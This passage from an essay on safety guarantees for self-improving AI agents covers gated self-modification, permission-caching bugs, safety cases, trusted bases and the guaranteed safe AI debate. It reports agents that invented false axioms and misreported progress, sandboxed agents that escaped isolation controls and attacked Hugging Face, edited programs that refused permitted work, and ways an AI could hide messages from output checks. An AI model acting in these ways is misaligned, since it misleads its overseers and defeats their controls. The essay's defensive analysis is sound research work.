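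Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, list three possible ways to protect the gate: make it unchangeable, have something outside the agent enforce it, or require every change to the gate to preserve the property it protects. They do not claim a complete solution. Wu and colleagues choose the second. In their design, the agent cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of past tests, and changing any of these requires a separate justification.

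A simple rule would preserve the property for the spending gate by letting a new gate approve a payment only if the old gate would have approved it. An agent could then lower the daily cap from $100 to $80 but not raise it to $200. It also could not undo a reduction, so if it mistakenly cut the cap to $0, someone outside the system would have to restore it.

### One error budget for all updates

Few changes to a neural network come with a proof, so the statistical Gödel machine of Wu and colleagues accepts an update if tests give strong enough evidence that it raises the average score.

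Testing each update separately is not enough, because small error rates add up over many updates, just as a judge's do over many tool calls. Wu and colleagues instead fix a budget δ for the whole life of the system and divide it among the tests. One way is to allow the k-th test an error probability of

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

These probabilities add up to no more than δ, however many tests there are. With a budget of δ = 5 per cent, the first test may use 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth only 0.045 per cent. The probability of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement is then at most 5 per cent. The gate must settle on the candidate before drawing the test data, and rejected candidates use up the budget too.

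In a short demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and compared each proposed version with the current one on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first proposal corrected 3,941 of the current version's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the gate accepted it. The next proposal corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, and the gate rejected it, although it had looked slightly better during development.

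Such caution also makes the gate more likely to reject good updates. In a simulation of a small but real improvement, a test with an error probability of 5 per cent accepted the improvement 28.7 per cent of the time. With the error probability allowed for the tenth test, the acceptance rate fell to 4.6 per cent, and no other test with that allowance and the same amount of data could have exceeded 14.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a fixed limit on how much evidence each test can provide, a gate with this kind of budget will almost certainly accept only finitely many updates, however long it runs.

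In another experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation. Accepting any update that looked better in eight quick comparisons led to at least one harmful update in 76.5 per cent of runs. The gate with the error budget accepted no harmful updates in 2,000 runs and ended with a slightly better program, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 per cent test for each update also accepted no harmful updates and needed fewer evaluations than the gate, so the experiment does not show that the shared budget was necessary for this task.

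The guarantee applies to an average score. An update could improve an assistant's average accuracy while also making it more likely to empty the user's account. A prohibition therefore needs its own check in addition to the statistical one.

### Limiting what the agent can become

Drawing new test data for every candidate takes a lot of resources. Wang and colleagues show that whether an agent can keep using the same data depends on the *capacity* of the models it might turn itself into. They measure capacity with the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible combination of yes and no.

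In one example, an agent uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes, and it is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points. If the agent keeps raising the degree, it can eventually fit any finite set of data, even random labels, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that it has learned anything.

Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of data survives self-modification if and only if all the models the agent could reach, taken together, have a bounded VC dimension. Bounding the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because a family with a single model has a VC dimension of 0, but infinitely many such families can together fit anything.

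The gate accepts a self-modification only if it passes two checks. The new model must belong to a family of limited capacity, chosen before anyone looks at the test data. Its measured error must also be lower than the current model's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most by which the measured error of any model in the family is likely to differ from its true error. Even if both measurements are off by ε, the true error falls by at least τ. With ε = 2 per cent and τ = 1 per cent, the measured error must fall by at least 5 percentage points. An agent that starts with a true error of 30 per cent can then make at most 30 updates, because each one lowers the true error by at least one point.

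An agent that exceeds the capacity limit may still succeed, since large neural networks often perform much better on new data than such worst-case theorems guarantee. The theorem also assumes that all data come from one unchanging distribution, so neither check protects an agent when conditions change.

### A shortcut that became unsafe

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to accepted updates when conditions change. Each run starts with a correct program that performs protected actions, such as writing a file or using a tool, only with permission. In every generation, a language model, which itself does not change, edits a program to produce two new versions. The loop tests these and the current version, then usually runs the cheapest one that passes.

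The researchers keep a separate record of every protected action, so a program cannot hide one by leaving it out of its output. They count a program as fully correct only if it also completes the work it has permission to do, so a program that refuses every request is safe but not correct.

In the main example, the original program checks with the permission service before every action, which uses 12 units. An edited version stores the answer and checks again only if the version number of its access token has changed. Looking up that number uses one unit. The edited version passes every test and uses far fewer units to run.

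The service then introduces delegated permissions, which depend on somebody else's permission. If that person loses theirs, the program loses its own, but its token's version number stays the same. The edited program therefore reuses the old answer and keeps acting without permission. The original program is still correct because it checks its permission every time.

The first experiment had 72 runs, 24 for each of three language models. After four generations in which every accepted program passed all the tests, the researchers introduced either delegated permissions or a similar change and added tests for it. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were now unsafe, while those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work. The programs edited by Qwen3 Coder were still correct, as were all the original programs.

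### Old scores keep unsafe programs running

Many self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier programs and their scores. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues placed the permission tasks inside components of two such systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They followed 48 runs and changed the permission rules after eight edits.

When the systems chose programs by their recorded scores, 22 of the 48 runs were still using an unsafe program after 100 edits, even though the archive in each of those runs also contained a correct one. In one run, the unsafe program dated from the third edit and had a recorded score of 0.108. It would have scored zero under the new tests, but its old score was still higher than those of the correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

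The researchers then copied the archives as they stood after 20 edits, retested all the programs, updated their scores and let the search continue. They compared the results after 60 edits with those of runs that kept the old scores. They also used independent tests, which combined events in ways that had never occurred during the search.

| Scores used | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
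| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

Refreshing the scores helped a lot but could not reveal errors the tests did not cover. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a change in permissions, checking request A updated the version number, which made the old answer to request B look current. The program then carried out B without permission.

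Safety depends on testing the program that is about to run. In the first experiment, some runs also chose programs from an archive by their old scores, and 22 of 72 ended with an unsafe program. All 22 were still unsafe when only the program the language model was about to edit had to pass the new tests. Requiring the program about to run to pass them made all 72 correct on the original suite.

### When every candidate fails

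A gate can detect a failure without stopping it. If the current program and both new versions fail, a common rule keeps the current one. In one set of runs, Zhang and colleagues counted 346 generations that ended with an unsafe program running after full testing had begun. In every case, the gate had rejected all three programs and the loop kept running the current one. Nearly all these cases involved Qwen3 Coder.

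To isolate the effect of the rule, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 unsafe programs to repair. In 14 of the 84 first attempts, everything failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, while going back to the original program made it safe.

But the original program may be wrong, and so may the last one that passed. When the researchers changed the permission rules, they retested the most recent program in each of the 72 runs that had passed the old tests. Twenty were unsafe and 15 had other faults. A system should therefore run an earlier program only if it passes the current tests, and pause if none does.

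Zhang and colleagues tested pausing by introducing a requirement that no earlier program met, including the original. In 23 of 24 runs, the language model produced a correct program in the next generation, and in the remaining run it needed two. During the extra generation, the system ran an unsafe program under the rule of keeping the current one, and ran nothing under the pausing rule. Pausing is safe for an assistant that acts only on request, but a moving car needs a verified baseline controller instead.

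The system must also choose which program to edit next, and this need not be the one it is running. The three models that had produced 42 unsafe programs tried to repair them over six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the latest version, compared with one when they had edited the original. The choice made almost no difference with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they repaired nearly everything either way.

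### The cost of checking

Safe updates can still be useful. The largest experiment had 288 sets of runs, each lasting 12 generations. Except where noted in the table, the gate used only half the tests for the first three generations. Savings are relative to the original program and don't account for the resources used for testing.

| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
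| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the latest version | 65 of 288 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original | 10 of 288 | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Check permission again at every action | 0 of 288 | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Go back to an earlier program that passes | 0 of 288 | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |
| Use all the tests from the start | 0 of 288 | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

Part of the larger saving in the first row came from skipping necessary checks. When each new version handled only one batch of work, testing used more resources than it saved. With 100 batches per version, going back to earlier programs that pass the tests reduced total resource use, including testing, by about 35 per cent.

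The third method is an external gate, like the one that protects the spending cap. It blocked every unauthorized action, whatever the edited program did, but it could not make a faulty program complete its permitted work.

These experiments used small, artificial tasks, with a correct starting program and correct tests. When Zhang and colleagues optimized customer-service agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, they found no clear increase in unauthorized actions over the generations. Their results show how failures can persist in an update loop but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

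### Does self-improvement rule out certification?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a system's future safety can be certified only if its behaviour has stopped changing. The central theorem is about a rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the change will preserve a given safety property.

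The theorem applies only to rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that installs a new version only with a proof that the version is safe never does this, if the proofs are sound. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

Even where the theorem applies, the conclusion about unchanging systems does not follow. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every question with an even number. The update rule adds 2 to each of a program's answers, unless the program answers 0 to question 0, in which case its successor always answers 1. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe and meets the theorem's other conditions, so no algorithm can predict its effect on safety for every program. But if a program always answers 2, its successor always answers 4, the next always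 answers 6, and so on. A one-line induction proves that every version is safe, even though the behaviour changes at each step. Engineers need a proof only for the system they build, as with Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any practical verifier can be fooled because it examines a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. This objection applies to testing but not to proof checking. Some programs, for example, passed Zhang and colleagues' original tests but failed the independent ones. A proof checker examines a finite argument about the code, and that argument can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof of the spending cap does for possible payments.

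The spending gate does not have to be a general AI, because it only has to compare a sum with the cap. It therefore avoids a further objection, that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to judge everything the AI does.

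## Judging a finished safety argument

A developer who has built a guarantee still has to convince others to rely on it. In aviation and nuclear power, developers do this with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes similar documents for large training runs, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity.

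A proof can be part of a safety case. For formal evidence, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking the proof, the tools, the match between the verified model and the real system, and the list of assumptions. A reviewer can leave the proof itself until late, because a computer can check it. No computer can check whether the proof is about the right thing, so a sensible order of questions is:

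1. What event does the argument exclude, in terms that a program could check?
2. For which actions or inputs, and for how long?
3. In which model of the system and its surroundings?
4. Which parts form the trusted base, and so have to work correctly?
5. What happens if an assumption is false?

Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries rule out a serious class of errors, but they do not show that the libraries have no security bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these errors are crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, so a library could still return a wrong answer. The proofs cover only 239 chosen entry points and inputs of limited size. The modelled machine is a RISC-V processor running Linux, so anyone who uses a different processor needs a further argument.

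### What the proof leaves out

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

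In 105 million automated trials, an AI agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in the runtime of Lean, the language the agents had used to write both the program and the proofs. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the bug could affect other Lean programs too, however good their proofs were.

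A trusted base can also grow without anyone noticing. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, had an AI agent prove a cryptographic library correct. An early version reported that the work was 97.1 per cent complete. An audit then found that 11 of the proofs depended on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. Five other proofs had caused proofs in neighbouring files to fail.

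The agent's instructions had forbidden both. A program enforced only the rule against changing the statement it was proving, and the agent obeyed that rule in all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues then wrote programs to enforce the other rules. A reviewer should therefore ask for a computer-generated list of every axiom, not the prover's own report.

Outside reviewers may find gaps that the builders missed. The Ethereum Foundation examined the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its review lists the known limitations and describes further gaps that were discovered only later.

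The last of the five questions is how much damage a failure could do. Suppose the $100 spending gate fails to record one transfer it has approved. That transfer was for at most $100, so the agent can spend at most $200 that day. If the agent can instead trigger the midnight reset at any time, it can spend any amount. Both failures break the proof, but protecting the reset matters far more.

### Guarantees that do not add up

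Suppose a company runs fifty agents, each with its own correct gate and a cap of $100 a day. Together they can spend $5,000. If *xᵢ* is what agent *i* spends, the fifty proofs establish only that

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀ ≤ 50 · 100 = 5,000

If the company meant to risk $100 in total, proving that each of its fifty agents will spend at most $100 does not establish that limit. It could cap each agent at $2, but then an agent that needs $3 has to stop even if the others have spent nothing. A shared gate with a single total avoids this, provided that it checks and records each proposal in one step. If agents can start new agents, separate caps don't limit the total unless somebody also controls the number of agents.

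Less obviously, two agents can together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone. Let *s* be a secret bit and *r* a random one. One agent publishes *r*, and the other publishes 0 if *r* and *s* are equal and 1 if they differ. Each message is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *s* is, so neither reveals anything about *s* by itself, but anyone who reads both can work out *s*.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose connecting guarantees through *contracts*. A contract specifies what a component assumes and what it then guarantees, with some probability. Their example is a care robot with three layers of checks. One layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the rules. Another uses sensors to determine whether current conditions are among those for which engineers certified the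 robot. A third controls its movements. The guarantee of each layer has to imply the assumption of the next. If U, O and F stand for the three guarantees, then

P(U, O and F all hold) = P(U) · P(O given U) · P(F given U and O)

If each of the three factors is 0.99, their product is about 0.97. Engineers who have measured each component only separately can instead add the failure rates and subtract the total from 1, which gives a probability of at least 1 − 3 · 0.01 = 0.97 however the failures are related. This lower bound weakens as components are added. At the same 1 per cent failure rate, it falls to 0.5 with fifty components and to zero with a hundred.

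Assuming that failures are independent lowers the estimated risk, but the assumption may be false. If two monitors each miss one violation in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same violation only one time in a million. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they may still miss one in a thousand. Bensalem and colleagues list systems with many agents as an open problem, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has made the composition of guarantees one of its research aims.

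### Isolation as an assumption

A reviewer can consider agents one at a time if they cannot influence each other. Events in 2026 showed the risk of assuming this. In August, the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated with one another, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them".

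Those controls were engineering measures, so the incident refuted no theorem. But it showed that the risk from a group of agents can't always be worked out from the risk of each agent alone, which a theorem might easily have assumed. Someone who argued that each agent was harmless alone, or who multiplied their separate risks, would have been wrong about the group.

OpenAI has since changed its containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that its strongest models tested the boundaries and found, among other things, communication between supposedly isolated tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, a monitor automatically stops the job if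 it detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These measures address different questions on the reviewer's list. Removing the connection is meant to make an action unavailable, whatever the model chooses. If that fails, the automatic stop limits the damage, but it cannot prevent the first forbidden action because it triggers only after the monitor detects something. An agent that performs ten actions a second could perform 350 more in the 35 seconds after the order, on top of those it performed before anyone noticed.

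### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to carry much more of the burden. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of systems with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model.

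The evidence can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. "Safety" here covers any essential requirement, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have audited or derived from physics. Requirements that hold in every possible world are at the top of the scale because they need no world model. "The gate never approves more than $100" comes close, because it concerns only the gate's own output. Specifications range from none to a complete description of everything people might want. The spending cap would be near the middle, because it is a limited rule that somebody wrote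 by hand.

Some researchers argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss failures and conditions change. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware should run only code that carries a proof of compliance, and that devices such as drones should check a proof before they act. The paper claims it would then be "provably physically impossible" for a system to break its rules. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that people could trust a proof too long for anyone to read, because the program that checks it needs only about 350 lines of code.

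The claim is correct about the mathematics, since no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. But the theorem is about a formal description of the hardware. To conclude that harm is physically impossible, someone also has to show that the description matches the actual chips and that the rules exclude the harm. Critics have focused on these two steps.

### Can the world model be good enough?

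Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that any guarantee will concern a simplified model, not the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers could guarantee that the landing software had certain properties but not that the spacecraft would land. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be simple and still be correct if it allows for everything that might happen. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it can support a proof if it is right. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a backup when observations contradict the model.

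The shields and barriers for a tank or a braking car work this way. But if the model assumes that people might do anything at all, the AI has hardly any action that is certain to be safe. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood fields such as electricity grids, and does not consider it promising for chatbots.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three further replies:

- The guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a proof in that model gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand.
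- An AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world that is predictable enough to model.
- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The first reply is useful only if engineers can justify a value for ε, which is hardest for events nobody has thought of. The second is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The third is right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, as was the assumption that OpenAI's agents were isolated.

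### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson doubts that anyone will produce a provably safe DNA synthesis machine or a chatbot that provably never misinforms. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich goes further, in a comment that Ammann quotes: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved."

Ammann answers that engineers can specify which states a particular system must not enter, without defining harm in general. AI tools can help by searching for cases missing from the specification. Omohundro makes a similar point about the proposal for DNA machines in a comment on the same article. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those, so no program would have to decide which sequences are dangerous.

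This turns a vague prohibition into one that a gate can enforce, just as an approved list of recipients does for email. The proof would ensure that the machine keeps to the list, and the board would remain responsible for what the list contains. The reply therefore preserves a provable rule, but it doesn't prove that nobody will come to harm. The two sides largely agree that there is no comparable list of harmless things for a chatbot to say.

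### Does the proof reach the actual machine?

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, without defects or secret alterations. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures that link a proof to a particular system. This is a reasonable engineering answer, but it adds the signature scheme, the hardware and the factory to the trusted base.

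Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship, also objects to the programme. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that nobody can prove useful facts about the weights of a large model. Ammann largely agrees but points out that the programme doesn't need such proofs, because a separate component can check the AI's outputs even if nobody understands the AI. The reply succeeds on this point because a proof about an external gate doesn't depend on the AI's weights, which is also why training can't break it.

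A very capable AI might still hide a message in an output that passes the check. Ammann suggests proving that the approved answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. With 1,023 acceptable answers and the option to decline, its choice could convey up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A commenter notes that the AI could also communicate through the time it takes to answer, so the one-bit limit holds only if the designers control the timing too. The bits also add up over many uses.

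### Useful where it is feasible, or where it is needed?

In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe guaranteed safe AI as suited to closed, well-understood fields when they discuss feasibility, but as necessary for AI in general when they argue for its importance. He calls it "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He also says that monitoring a running system is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were a guarantee.

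The last point is more a criticism of the name than of the method. If a guarantee depends on assumptions, people have a good reason to monitor them. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together protect a great deal, including power grids, water supplies and most software, and that this would limit what a hostile AI or person could do. That is plausible, but securing these systems doesn't guarantee what a general-purpose assistant will do. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks with formally checkable answers, and nobody in the discussion gives a figure.

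### The cost of proofs

Until recently, cost was among the most practical objections to verification. Few companies would pay for proofs eight times as long as their code, which is the ratio Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives for CompCert, a verified compiler.

AI has since made proofs much cheaper and faster to produce. Sun and colleagues studied a cryptographic library whose developers had needed three people and five months to verify it. After the researchers added their checks against invented axioms, an AI system constructed a new proof in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the AI was given the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts. But the system also verified a library that nobody had verified before. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's agents translated Andrew Wiles's proof of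 Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checked form in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the work to take several years.

For software with a clear specification, the effort of writing proofs is therefore no longer a strong objection. Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that "many of the greatest challenges arise earlier in the process", in modelling and specification. The 2026 results do little to address this. In the work on Signal by Chaudhuri and colleagues, autonomous agents wrote the proofs, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling as well, with people auditing the results. But a program's code can be examined in full, and no such text exists for a hospital or an economy, so easier proofs about programs are weak evidence that good world models will soon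 be easier to build.

### Proofs that rest on cryptography

A proof may also assume that a cryptographic scheme is secure, and a new attack can make that assumption false. Suppose engineers have proved that a payment gate approves a transfer above $100 only if it carries a digital signature valid for the user's key. Someone then finds an attack that halves the key's effective strength from 128 bits to 64, which reduces an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

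The theorem would still be true after the attack. But people rely on it because they believe only the user can produce such a signature, and the attack would make that belief much less safe. The signatures that link a proof to a particular machine have the same weakness. So do the proofs about Signal, which can establish that the code follows the protocol but not that the mathematical problems its security depends on are hard to solve.

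A reviewer should ask which cryptographic schemes an argument uses and how quickly the operator could replace them. The gate could also require two signatures based on unrelated mathematical problems, so a forger would have to break both.
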